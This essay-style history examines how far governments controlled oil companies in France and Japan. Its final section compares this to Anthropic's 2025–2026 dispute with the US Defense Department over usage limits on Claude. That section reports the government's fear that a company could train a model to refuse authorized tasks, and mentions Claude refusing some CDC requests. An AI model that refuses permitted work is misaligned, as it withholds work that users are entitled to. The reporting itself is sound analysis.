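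Later that month Saddam Hussein, then the second most powerful man in Iraq, came to Paris and reached an agreement with the French government. CFP had lost its property, but it could keep buying its usual 23.75 percent of the oil from the nationalized fields for ten years, on roughly its old terms. Its British, American and Dutch partners got no such promise. IPC and Iraq settled the rest of their dispute the following February.

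France gained much more than oil. Styan (1999), in *Franco-Iraqi relations and Fifth Republic foreign policy, 1958-1990*, finds that France greatly increased its sales of arms and advanced technology to Iraq in the 1970s and also sold it a nuclear reactor. Arms makers and diplomats therefore had their own reasons to want CFP to cooperate with Baghdad. CFP had an obvious reason to agree and gave up little except solidarity with its partners, so its acceptance does not show that Paris could have made it act against its own interests.

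### Elf in Gabon, Biafra and Angola

ERAP and the French presidency worked together more closely in Africa than in the Middle East. Africa Confidential's *Totally elfin* (1999) describes Elf as a "political instrument" that provided both the motive and the excuse for French policies on the continent. According to the newsletter, Elf's deals with African governments also committed France to keeping those governments in power.

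Gabon, a former French colony with few people and a lot of oil, is the best-known example. In 1964 French troops reversed a coup against its president, Léon M'ba. One of ERAP's forerunners was already pumping oil in Gabon, though ERAP itself did not yet exist and so cannot have been the reason. M'ba's successor, Omar Bongo, ruled from 1967 until 2009. Elf's subsidiary provided much of his government's income, and France kept soldiers in the country.

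The careers of some officials show how close Elf and the French state were. Maurice Robert ran the African operations of the French foreign intelligence service before joining Elf in the 1970s, and in 1979 he became the French ambassador to Gabon. Someone with his connections could carry requests between the presidency and the company without putting anything in writing.

Oil probably mattered less in Biafra, the region of Nigeria that declared independence in May 1967. ERAP had a subsidiary there, and critics have long accused France of helping the rebels to get their oil. De Gaulle's government never recognized Biafra, but it declared support for self-determination in July 1968 and let weapons reach the rebels through Gabon and Ivory Coast. De Gaulle also wanted to weaken Nigeria, a large English-speaking country whose neighbors were mostly former French colonies, and the president of Ivory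 Coast was urging him to help. Shell and BP produced most of the region's oil. A Biafran victory might have given ERAP a larger share, but de Gaulle had enough other reasons to support the rebels.

In Angola, Elf produced oil offshore under agreements with the MPLA government, which Gulf Oil had briefly refused to pay in 1975. Former Elf executives later said that the company had also paid UNITA, the government's enemy. If so, Elf was protecting its wells whichever side won the war. French policy may have benefited from contacts on both sides, but Elf had a commercial reason to pay both without a French president suggesting it.

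### What the Elf trial established

Loïk Le Floch-Prigent, who ran Elf from 1989 to 1993, later described it as an arm of the French state in Africa and a kind of intelligence office in the oil-producing countries. Magistrates were investigating him for theft at the time, so he had good reason to present Elf's secret payments as service to the nation.

The criminal court in Paris tried 37 people in 2003 and convicted 30 on 12 November. It sentenced Le Floch-Prigent and his deputy Alfred Sirven to five years in prison each. André Tarallo, who had managed Elf's African business for decades, got four years and a fine of €2 million. An appeal court later raised his prison term to seven years. The case concerned more than €300 million that had left the company, mostly while Le Floch-Prigent was in charge. The court found that executives and middlemen had used Elf's money for their own benefit,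 including to pay for Le Floch-Prigent's divorce.

The defendants also said that Elf had regularly paid African presidents and their circles, that French presidents had known about it, and that French politicians had taken some of the money. Le Floch-Prigent said that the money had long gone mainly to the Gaullists and that President François Mitterrand had asked him to spread it more evenly. Much of this may be true, and several executives described the system in similar terms. But the court was judging the misuse of company assets and did not try any African or French president, so its convictions do not prove that a particular leader took a particular payment.

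French law had made this kind of theft easier. Until 2000, French companies could legally pay foreign officials to win contracts and deduct the payments from their taxes. If Elf sent $10 million to a Swiss account as a secret commission for a minister abroad, an auditor couldn't ask the minister for a receipt, so the executive who controlled the account could keep $2 million with little risk.

The trial therefore only partly supports the idea that the French state used Elf. Governments had tolerated a secret system because they thought it served French interests in Africa. The executives who ran the system then used it for themselves, and Elf's shareholders, including the state, lost money as a result. Gabonese and Angolans may have lost more, because any bribe that persuaded a president to accept less for his country's oil reduced their public revenue.

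### Did state ownership bring state control?

The political scientist Harvey Feigenbaum had argued long before the trial that the French state did not really control its oil companies. *Politics of public enterprise*, his study of fifty years of French oil policy, concludes that state companies failed to promote either the government's goals or the public interest, and that regulation protected the companies instead. He gives two main reasons. Officials believed that managers should be free to run their companies and pursue profits, and regulators had gone to the same elite schools as the managers, moved between the same jobs and saw few alternatives to what the companies wanted. A French joke of the period was that the state strictly controlled private businesses but not the ones it owned.

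The refining law of 1931 fits his argument, since it was meant to free France from the majors and also guaranteed sales for CFP. A dispute over Libya fifty years later fits it too. In early 1981, just after Libya announced a merger with Chad, a former French colony, the French public learned that Elf had signed a contract with Libya. The industry minister, André Giraud, cancelled the contract and denied that he had known of it or approved it. Multinational Monitor (1981) found the denial odd, since the state owned about 65 percent of Elf.

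If Giraud was telling the truth, Elf had made an agreement with a government that French troops might soon have to fight, and the responsible minister had not known about it. That would strongly support Feigenbaum's argument. If he was lying, the government had approved the contract and abandoned it when it became embarrassing, and Elf had done nothing wrong. In either case, the minister could stop the deal once he wanted to, which gave him more control over Elf than Edward Heath had over BP in 1973. It was still a crude form of control, because the contract was cancelled only after newspapers had discovered it.

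Other historians see more conflict than Feigenbaum's account suggests. Naughton (1999), in *The ambiguous partnership Elf Aquitaine and the French government 1976-1986*, finds that governments did use their powers as owner, often against the wishes of Elf's managers, but also came to rely on Elf's money. The managers used their connections in the senior civil service to get what they wanted. By this period Elf could finance itself and behaved more and more like a private multinational, and the government began to sell its shares in 1986.

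Styan draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar connections. He thinks state ownership and the shared outlook of businessmen, politicians and officials help explain why French policy toward Iraq stayed so steady, even after the socialists came to power in 1981. The same friendships could make it hard for a minister to discipline Elf, but they could also make it easy for him to cooperate with the company as long as both sides wanted the same thing.

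Feigenbaum is probably right that owning a company did not let French governments direct it from day to day, but "lack of control" is too strong for the whole record. De Gaulle's government created ERAP to break into the majors' business, and ERAP did. The state's regulatory power also gave it leverage over companies it did not own, both in the dispute over ERAP's Iraqi contract and during the 1973 embargo. This suggests that the government had more control over the French oil market than over its oil companies.

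### Total, Conoco and Iran

By the 1990s the French state was selling its oil companies. It had sold most of its shares in CFP, by then called Total, when the company began negotiating for an Iranian contract that an American company had just lost.

In March 1995 the American company Conoco signed a contract worth about $1 billion to develop two oil and gas fields off the Iranian island of Sirri. President Bill Clinton's administration was trying to isolate Iran, which it accused of supporting terrorism and seeking nuclear weapons. Within days Clinton announced an order forbidding Americans to develop Iranian oil, and Conoco withdrew. It had wanted the contract and gave it up only because its home government intervened. It had little choice, since going ahead would have broken American law.

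Total signed a contract for the same fields that July. The American policy hurt Conoco and its owners, but Iran still got its fields developed. In 1996 Congress tried to deter such deals with a law that threatened sanctions against foreign companies that invested heavily in Iranian oil and gas.

In September 1997 Total agreed anyway to lead a $2 billion project in South Pars, a huge gas field in the Persian Gulf, with Russia's Gazprom and Malaysia's Petronas as partners. It had just sold its refining business in the United States, so Washington had less to punish there. The French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, defended the deal and said that American laws did not apply in France. The European Union also rejected the American law and threatened to challenge it at the World Trade Organization. In May 1998 the United States waived the sanctions for all three companies.

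The French government welcomed both contracts, but Total had strong commercial reasons to sign them and no longer had the state as a major owner. It was pursuing its own business with political protection, which a company can have without being a tool of its government. That protection was limited because Total's shares traded in New York, so American bribery law applied to it regardless of the French government's position on the sanctions. In 2013 Total agreed to pay $398 million to settle American charges that it had bribed an Iranian official to win contracts in the 1990s.

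## Japanese oil companies between Tokyo, Washington and the producers

After the Second World War Japan, like France in 1920, had no large oil company of its own. By 1973 it imported 99 percent of its oil, according to *Japan Fears for Oil*, a newspaper report from that November. The majors sold it most of this oil and owned large shares of several Japanese refiners. Japan also relied on the United States for its defense and for much of its export trade. A Japanese company that bought directly from a producing country could therefore get its government into trouble with Washington, as happened over Iranian oil in 1953 and 1979.

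### The voyage of the Nissho Maru

In April 1953 the tanker Nissho Maru loaded diesel oil and gasoline at Abadan, the Iranian refinery that Anglo-Iranian still claimed to own. A British boycott had kept away nearly all other buyers. The year before, the Royal Navy had forced another tanker carrying Iranian oil, the Rose Mary, into the British port of Aden. The Nissho Maru had declared a false destination when it left Japan and passed through the Strait of Hormuz at night. On 9 May it docked at Kawasaki with 15,300 long tons of fuel, which had cost an average of 5.35 cents a gallon, Time reported. That is about $2.25 a barrel for refined products.

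The ship belonged to Idemitsu Kosan, a medium-sized company that sold fuel in Japan and had no wells. According to Asia Times, it had been importing gasoline from California until the American majors cut off its supplies to keep control of the Japanese market. Iran needed a buyer as badly as Idemitsu needed a supplier. *Energy and Japan-Iran Relations in 1950s* (Abdoly, 2018) describes the nine-year agreement they signed on 14 February 1953. Idemitsu promised to take 5 million barrels in the first eighteen months, at nearly 30 percent below the international price. The Nissho Maru's first cargo was roughly 120,000 barrels, so Idemitsu would have needed about forty such voyages.

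The Shashi's *Standing against the international oil cartel* gives the founder, Sazo Idemitsu, a nobler motive, describing him as a man who refused to submit to either the majors or the output limits of Japan's own oil industry. He may well have been such a man, but in this case acting on his principles also offered him cheap fuel. He was also cautious, taking about half a year to decide that the purchase was worth the risk after an Iranian lawyer living in the United States proposed it in March 1952.

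The Japanese government did not want the deal. Japan had regained its independence only in April 1952, had no diplomatic relations with Iran, and was under pressure from Britain. But the Foreign Ministry learned of Idemitsu's contacts with Iran in January 1953 and did not stop them. On 30 April, with the tanker on its way home, the ministry told the British that it knew nothing about the transaction and could not intervene in a private deal, although it had known about the talks for more than three months. Azimi writes in *Japan's Iran Moment* that the government rebuked Idemitsu, but it imposed no penalty. The voyage was very popular in Japan, and Washington did not object to it.

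The day before the ship docked, Anglo-Iranian asked a court for an order to prevent the unloading (The Press' *Oil Sold to Japan* (1953)). The law report *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v. Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha* (2021) explains that the company's claim to the cargo depended on whether a Japanese court should recognize a nationalization that the company considered confiscation without compensation. Idemitsu finished unloading on 13 May, and on 27 May the Tokyo District Court refused the order. The Iranian law provided for compensation, and the judges would not decide whether it was enough. The company appealed without success and gave up in October.

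### How Tokyo took up Idemitsu's cause

Idemitsu had collected three cargoes and was preparing for a fourth when the coup of August 1953 removed Mossadegh. His successor, General Fazlollah Zahedi, wanted to end Idemitsu's discount, which had reached 50 percent. The discount became harder to defend after the consortium of 1954, whose members promised to buy Iran's own 12.5 percent of the output at the international price. Iran would now lose money on every barrel it sold to Idemitsu for less.

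After Japan and Iran restored diplomatic relations in November 1953, Japanese diplomats began to press Idemitsu's case. In September 1956 the Japanese embassy complained to Iran's foreign minister that Iran was breaking the agreement, and offered to arrange long-term purchases by five of Japan's large independent oil companies. In trade talks, Japan in effect insisted on a discount of 8 to 9 percent and held back purchases of Iranian salt. Iran still refused, and the contract with Idemitsu lapsed.

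Abdoly argues that the Japanese government cared less about Idemitsu's profits than about a cheap, steady supply from companies the majors did not own. The offer on behalf of five companies supports this view. Idemitsu had acted on its own and against the government's wishes in 1953, and the government adopted the company's aim once it no longer risked a quarrel with Britain. By 1970 Iran supplied more than 40 percent of Japan's imported oil, but nearly all of that oil came through the consortium Idemitsu had tried to bypass.

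### The Arabian Oil Company

Japan got oil wells of its own in the Persian Gulf through another private businessman, Taro Yamashita. In December 1957 his company won a Saudi concession off the Neutral Zone, a strip of desert that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait shared. The new Arabian Oil Company took over the concession, and in July 1958 Kuwait granted it the Kuwaiti half of the same waters. According to MEED's *Saudi Arabia the target as Japan refines its Middle East strategy*, the two governments wanted someone different from the American firms already there and approached Japan. The National's *Old partner Japan back as sun rises on new day for oil* instead credits Yamashita, whom it calls politically connected, with "undercutting the majors", which he did by offering to pay more than they did.

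Time reported that the Japanese agreed to give the host governments 56 percent of the profits. On a barrel with a profit of $1.60, a fifty-fifty split gave the host government 80 cents, and the new terms gave it about 90 cents. The extra ten cents was a modest cost for a company with no other oil, but the same offer would have cost a major far more because its other host governments would have wanted the same terms. Other newcomers paid still more. In 1958 Standard Oil of Indiana, an American company outside the Seven Sisters, agreed to pay 75 percent for an Iranian concession. Idemitsu bid for Iranian acreage that year and lost to Standard Oil of Indiana.

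According to *How Yamashita Tarō Discovered One of the Richest Oil Regions*, the Japanese government announced its support after Yamashita had signed the Saudi agreement, and he then brought in other Japanese companies as partners. The venture nearly failed when a fire on the drilling platform burned for eleven days and cost $780,000, and the shareholders refused to put up more money. The first successful well came in just in time, producing 6,000 barrels a day, and by then the government had promised to help.

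Krane and Koyama, in *Energy Security Through FDI*, trace Japanese investment in the Gulf to the shortages and price increases of the 1970s, which led the government to finance private companies' "national projects". Those events cannot explain the Arabian Oil Company, in which an entrepreneur took the first risk before the state became involved, and which found oil more than a decade before the 1973 embargo.

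The Saudi half of the concession expired on 27 February 2000, after long talks to renew it failed, according to MEES's *Saudi Arabia And AOC* (2000). The Saudis had wanted Japan to pay for a railway to their mineral deposits, and Tokyo decided the oil was not worth the cost.

### Loans for exploration

In 1967 the government set up a public corporation to finance the search for oil abroad. It took the name Japan National Oil Corporation (JNOC) in 1978, when it also became responsible for emergency stocks. JNOC left most of the drilling to private companies and supported them by buying shares, making loans and guaranteeing bank loans. By 1998 it had lent money to 112 exploration companies, according to MEES's *MITI Minister Plans Closure Of 10 Japanese Exploration Companies* (1998).

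If a project failed to find oil, JNOC could waive the loan. Energy News Bulletin's *JNOC crashed by severe diet* reports that critics blamed this practice for the corporation's huge debts. Suppose a well costs 100 to drill and has a one-in-five chance of yielding oil worth 300. It returns 60 on average, so it is not worth drilling. But if JNOC lends an oil company 70 of the cost, interest-free, and is repaid only if the well succeeds, the company risks 30 of its own money for a one-in-five chance of keeping 230, which is worth 46 on average. The company can expect to gain 16 and JNOC to lose 56.

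A government might accept such losses in exchange for a safer oil supply. In 1967 the Japanese government's advisers set a goal that by 1985, 30 percent of oil imports would come from fields developed by Japanese companies, but Japan never came near that share in the corporation's lifetime. Krane and Koyama describe the supply from Japanese-owned production in the Gulf as small but steady.

The losses were large. In 2000 JNOC closed five exploration companies, including one that had looked for oil off the Falkland Islands, and expected to lose most of the 6.31 billion yen it had spent on their projects (The Japan Times' *Japan National Oil closes five exploration firms* (2000)). Japan Oil Development, which worked mainly in the Middle East, had accumulated losses of 340 billion yen by March 2002 (The Japan Times' *METI to allow JNOC units to join operations* (2003)).

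The government eventually decided to liquidate the corporation and sell its shares in the healthier companies. Oil & Gas Journal's *Japan pulling the plug on support for JNOC's E&D investments* describes this as a change from a policy based on energy security to one based on financial returns. For more than thirty years, private companies had looked for oil because the government wanted them to, but the government was paying for much of the search. Their willingness to serve its policy therefore shows little about what they would have done at their own expense.

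### The statement of November 1973

Owning wells in the Gulf did not protect Japan from the Arab production cuts of October 1973, because the wells stood in Arab waters. That November, the Arabian Oil Company's president, Sohei Mizuno, hurried back to Tokyo from meetings with King Faisal and the leaders of Kuwait, bringing a Saudi warning for the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka (The Hindu's *Saudi Arabia's warning to Japan*). The Saudi oil minister, Zaki Yamani, said he doubted that his government had issued an ultimatum, but that Japan should impose some kind of sanctions on Israel if it wanted to escape the cuts.

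Like the Aramco executives who had carried the king's threats to Washington earlier that year, Mizuno had a concession to protect and was delivering a host government's message to his own.

Japanese officials were not well prepared to judge such messages. *Navigating a Sea of Interests* (Abou Khalil, 2023) reports that on 17 October, the day the Arab governments announced their cuts, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a study session where outside experts explained to senior officials what the posted price was and how crude oil reached Japan. Neither MITI nor the Foreign Ministry knew yet that the Arab producers considered Japan unfriendly.

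MITI, the ministry responsible for industry, thought Japan had to support the Arab position to get its oil. The foreign ministry wanted the opposite. Its vice minister, Shinsaku Hogen, pointed out that most of Japan's Middle Eastern oil came through the majors. He argued that if Japan offended the United States, the majors might stop delivering it, and Japanese exports to America might suffer.

In mid-November Henry Kissinger visited Tokyo and urged the government not to give in. The Japanese asked whether the United States would replace any oil they lost, and it would not. A few days later the Arab producers exempted most of the European Community from their next cut, but not Japan.

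On 22 November the chief cabinet secretary, Susumu Nikaido, called on Israel to withdraw from all the territories it had occupied in 1967. He warned that Japan "may have to reconsider" its policy toward Israel, as *Japanese Perceptions on the Arab Israeli Conflict* records. The next day the State Department said that it regretted the statement but appreciated Japan's difficulties (The New York Times' *U.S. Says It Regrets Japan's Arab Stand* (1973)). The two governments had probably settled most of their differences before Nikaido spoke. In December the deputy prime minister, Takeo Miki, toured the Middle East promising economic aid, and on Christmas Day the Arab producers declared Japan friendly.

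*Japanese Foreign Policy toward the Middle East 1973 to 1990* judges that the statement never went beyond rhetoric, since Japan did not reconsider its policy toward Israel. If so, Japan gave up little by making it. The majors did not punish Japan for it, though Hogen had feared they would. They were already dividing the shortage among their customers by their own rule.

Mizuno probably did not change the government's mind by himself. MITI had its own reasons to want a pro-Arab statement, and Europe's exemption showed that such a statement could win concessions.

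### Buying Iran's oil during the hostage crisis

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Eight days later President Jimmy Carter banned imports of Iranian oil. The ban did not stop American companies from trading Iranian oil or shipping it to other countries, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Selected Diplomatic Posts*. Japanese companies that bought the oil that America refused were therefore not breaking American law. But Carter wanted to isolate Iran, and had written to Japan's prime minister, Masayoshi Ohira, explaining why.

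Iran offered Japan, at a high price, oil it had meant for the United States. The Foreign Ministry wanted to consult the United States and Europe before Japanese companies bought more, but MITI saw no problem as long as the price was not excessive. The companies feared that Iran would otherwise stop selling to America's allies altogether. Within weeks, they had bought 21 million barrels at up to $45 a barrel, about twice the average OPEC price (Time's *Good Will Toward Men?*). At $45 a barrel, the oil would have cost $945 million, and it was enough for about four days of Japanese consumption.

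After talking to senior diplomats, MITI's minister asked the companies to stop buying on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes without a long-term contract. Abou Khalil writes that twelve companies disregarded the request. One Japanese official said that the companies and lower-level MITI officials had overlooked it, while another said that the tankers had already been on their way to Japan when the government decided against the purchases.

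If the oil was already at sea, the companies had obeyed a rule that changed too late. If MITI's junior officials had let them go ahead, the companies were following one part of the government and defying another. In either case, they were not simply defying the government. But neither explanation accounts for the fact that some companies paid unreasonable prices after MITI had warned them not to.

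In December Secretary of State Cyrus Vance complained to the Japanese foreign minister, Saburo Okita, in Paris. An American official accused the trading companies of buying with "unseemly haste", and another said the companies had never quibbled over the price. Tokyo replied that Iran had threatened to suspend talks on Japan's oil supply for 1980 unless Japan bought.

Japanese officials also said that American companies had cut their shipments to Japan from 1.4 million barrels a day in 1978 to about 1 million, partly to fill orders at home first. If this was true, the American firms had treated Japan less evenly than the majors did in 1973. Ohira cited a much larger drop, from 1.9 million barrels to 400,000, but he was probably counting other foreign suppliers and cuts still to come. American officials were skeptical because Japan had a hundred days' supply in storage.

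Ohira had more at stake than a few days' oil, because Japan exported $26 billion a year to the United States. Time reported that he told the trading companies to buy no more from Iran than they had before the crisis. Japan could therefore keep its existing Iranian supplies but would stop buying the oil that Iran had previously sold to American customers.

The companies became more careful, but it is hard to say how much of this was obedience. Later in December three of them suspended talks with Iran because of its prices, and three others were in no hurry to accept Iran's offer of oil at about $30 a barrel (*Iran drops asking price for oil in Japanese deal*). In April 1980 Iran demanded an increase of $2.50, to $35. The Japanese companies refused even though Iran threatened to cut them off (*Iran set to cut off Japan oil*), and shipments stopped. The refusal suited Ohira well because Washington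 was pressing Japan to join its sanctions. But the oil market was also easing, and a company that had paid $45 in a panic had good reason not to overpay again.

Some of the caution was only for show. To escape criticism, Japan reportedly spread out deliveries of oil it had already bought, so that some arrived as late as January 1980 (The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan finds trail of Iranian oil leads to American ports*). The Japanese felt less guilty after learning that Iranian oil had also been reaching the United States.

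### Was there a "Japan Inc."?

Foreigners used to speak of "Japan Inc.", as if the country's ministries and companies formed one firm with the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) as its head office. MITI did have power over oil. From 1962 the law required its permission to build or expand a refinery, and companies that depended on these permits had reason to follow even its informal requests.

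In *The Business of the Japanese State* (1987), a history of Japanese energy policy, the political scientist Richard Samuels describes the relationship between the state and the companies as "reciprocal consent". The state gets a say in an industry, and in return the companies get protection and money and keep control of their business. Llewelyn Hughes's *Globalizing Oil* (2014), which compares Japan with France and the United States, also starts from what the companies wanted. Hughes argues that this depended on how earlier policies had shaped them, especially whether they produced crude abroad or only refined and sold it at home. Japan had many refiners with little crude of their own, so it had no company that could do for Tokyo what BP might have done for London.

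JNOC fits Samuels's description closely, because the state supplied money and absorbed losses while private companies did most of the exploring. The description also fits a small episode from 1973, when Tanaka wanted the government to distribute oil itself, with coupons handed out at post offices. MITI refused because it did not have nearly enough staff. It could not ration oil without the companies, so it had to bargain with them.

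Idemitsu's 1953 voyage is a poorer fit, because the company had neither sought nor received its government's consent. The 1979 purchases fit only partly. MITI had agreed to them in principle but then changed its mind, and twelve of the companies bought anyway. But someone arranged for the deliveries to arrive slowly enough to escape notice. If that was a ministry, a believer in "Japan Inc." could argue that the disobedience was partly staged for Washington. The report does not name anyone, though, and the companies had their own reasons to avoid attention.

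The Japanese government did sometimes lead. After the Arabian Oil Company lost its Saudi concession in 2000, MITI proposed regular energy talks with Iran, and *Oil and Power* treats this as the first major step toward a Japanese stake in Azadegan, a huge Iranian oil field. In 2004 the Japanese company Inpex, in which the state was a large shareholder, agreed to take 75 percent of the project. Washington objected because of Iran's nuclear program. Inpex's share fell to 10 percent in 2006, and the company withdrew in 2010 to avoid American sanctions.

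## Frontier AI firms and their governments, 2025–2026

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. On 29 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Trump at the White House. At the time, Anthropic was still fighting the Defense Department in court and was working with other federal agencies on cybersecurity.

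### What Anthropic had sold to the military

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

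Anthropic wanted to work with the government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had been the first frontier AI firm to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is his own, and he gave it in a statement meant partly to show the company's patriotism. If it is right, Anthropic gave up substantial revenue to pursue an aim it shared with Washington. But Amodei presented the cutoff as the company's choice and mentioned no request, so it is not evidence that Anthropic was obeying anyone.

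The department used Claude under a usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do. The department's version was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets with no human involved.

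Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. If an officer had used Claude to pick targets for an autonomous drone, he would have broken a contract, but Anthropic would probably never have found out.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

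In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic prohibited. The department objected to letting a supplier set the rules. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

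Anthropic thought that "lawful" allowed too much. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Human analysts could hardly read such records for millions of people, but an AI model could assemble them into a profile of each person. Such a program might be legal and still be the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

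He objected to autonomous weapons on more practical grounds. He wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

Military planners have to consider emergencies nobody has planned for, so the limits could matter even though the department said it had no plans to cross either line. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for a company executive to answer the phone. This is the best argument for the department's position, and it would justify choosing another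 supplier.

Michael made the broader claim in an internal memorandum that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in the chain of operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond the usage limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had made the remark to a software vendor, and the government's records do not show whether the concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

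On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and the rest of the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it in court.

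Amodei refused on 26 February. According to Fortune (2026), he said the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier without disrupting military operations.

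The government had said exactly what it wanted, set a deadline and named the penalty, and Anthropic still refused. The company clearly acted independently, at least on these two points. It had given the department almost everything else it asked for.

### The blacklisting

Trump announced the ban in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase out its products. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time.

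A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under his announcement, a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to answer emails from shoe shops would have had to give up one or the other. The law he relied on let him keep a supplier out of sensitive information systems, such as those that control weapons or carry intelligence, but it didn't cover a bootmaker's emails to its customers.

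Federal agencies began to comply within hours. State Department staff were told in an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury announced the following Monday that it was also ending its use of Anthropic's products.

The department wrote down its reasons only afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

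Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat. A department that feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have been close to signing a new contract with it. The department's threat makes more sense as a way to force Anthropic to sign, or to punish it for refusing in public.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the president's ban and the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during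 a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

For the next few months, Anthropic could not work on Defense Department contracts but could still sell to other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department but could use it elsewhere.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Under her ruling, the department could choose another supplier but could not organize a boycott of Anthropic.

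The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin rejected this because the two limits had been in place for two years while the department cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael had also written in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

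Lin's argument that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the department's terms is less convincing than her others. She thought the government had admitted this when it told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. But Hegseth had offered on 24 February to spare the company if it accepted the terms, and he probably would have been satisfied if Amodei had signed. Anthropic's refusal was therefore a necessary cause of the punishment, even if its public criticism made the punishment worse.

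On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the law in this case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. They took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier can be a risk without intending harm.

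The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it probably meant only her reading of the other law, because it rejected the retaliation claim that she had accepted.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she argued that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of risk that allows the department to blacklist it. The Clearinghouse's summary attributes the opposite view to her, apparently by mistake.

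The two courts also emphasized different facts about how Claude works. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, while the majority in Washington stressed that the company builds restrictions into its models beforehand. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody accused the company of malice, but the episode shows that a supplier's choices during training can stop a government from using a product as it wants.

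The department tests each new Claude model before using it, and the government never explained why those tests would miss a hidden restriction. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The fear that a company might train its own preferences into a model is reasonable, but it applies to every AI company, and Anthropic differed only in its refusal and the public quarrel.

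Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

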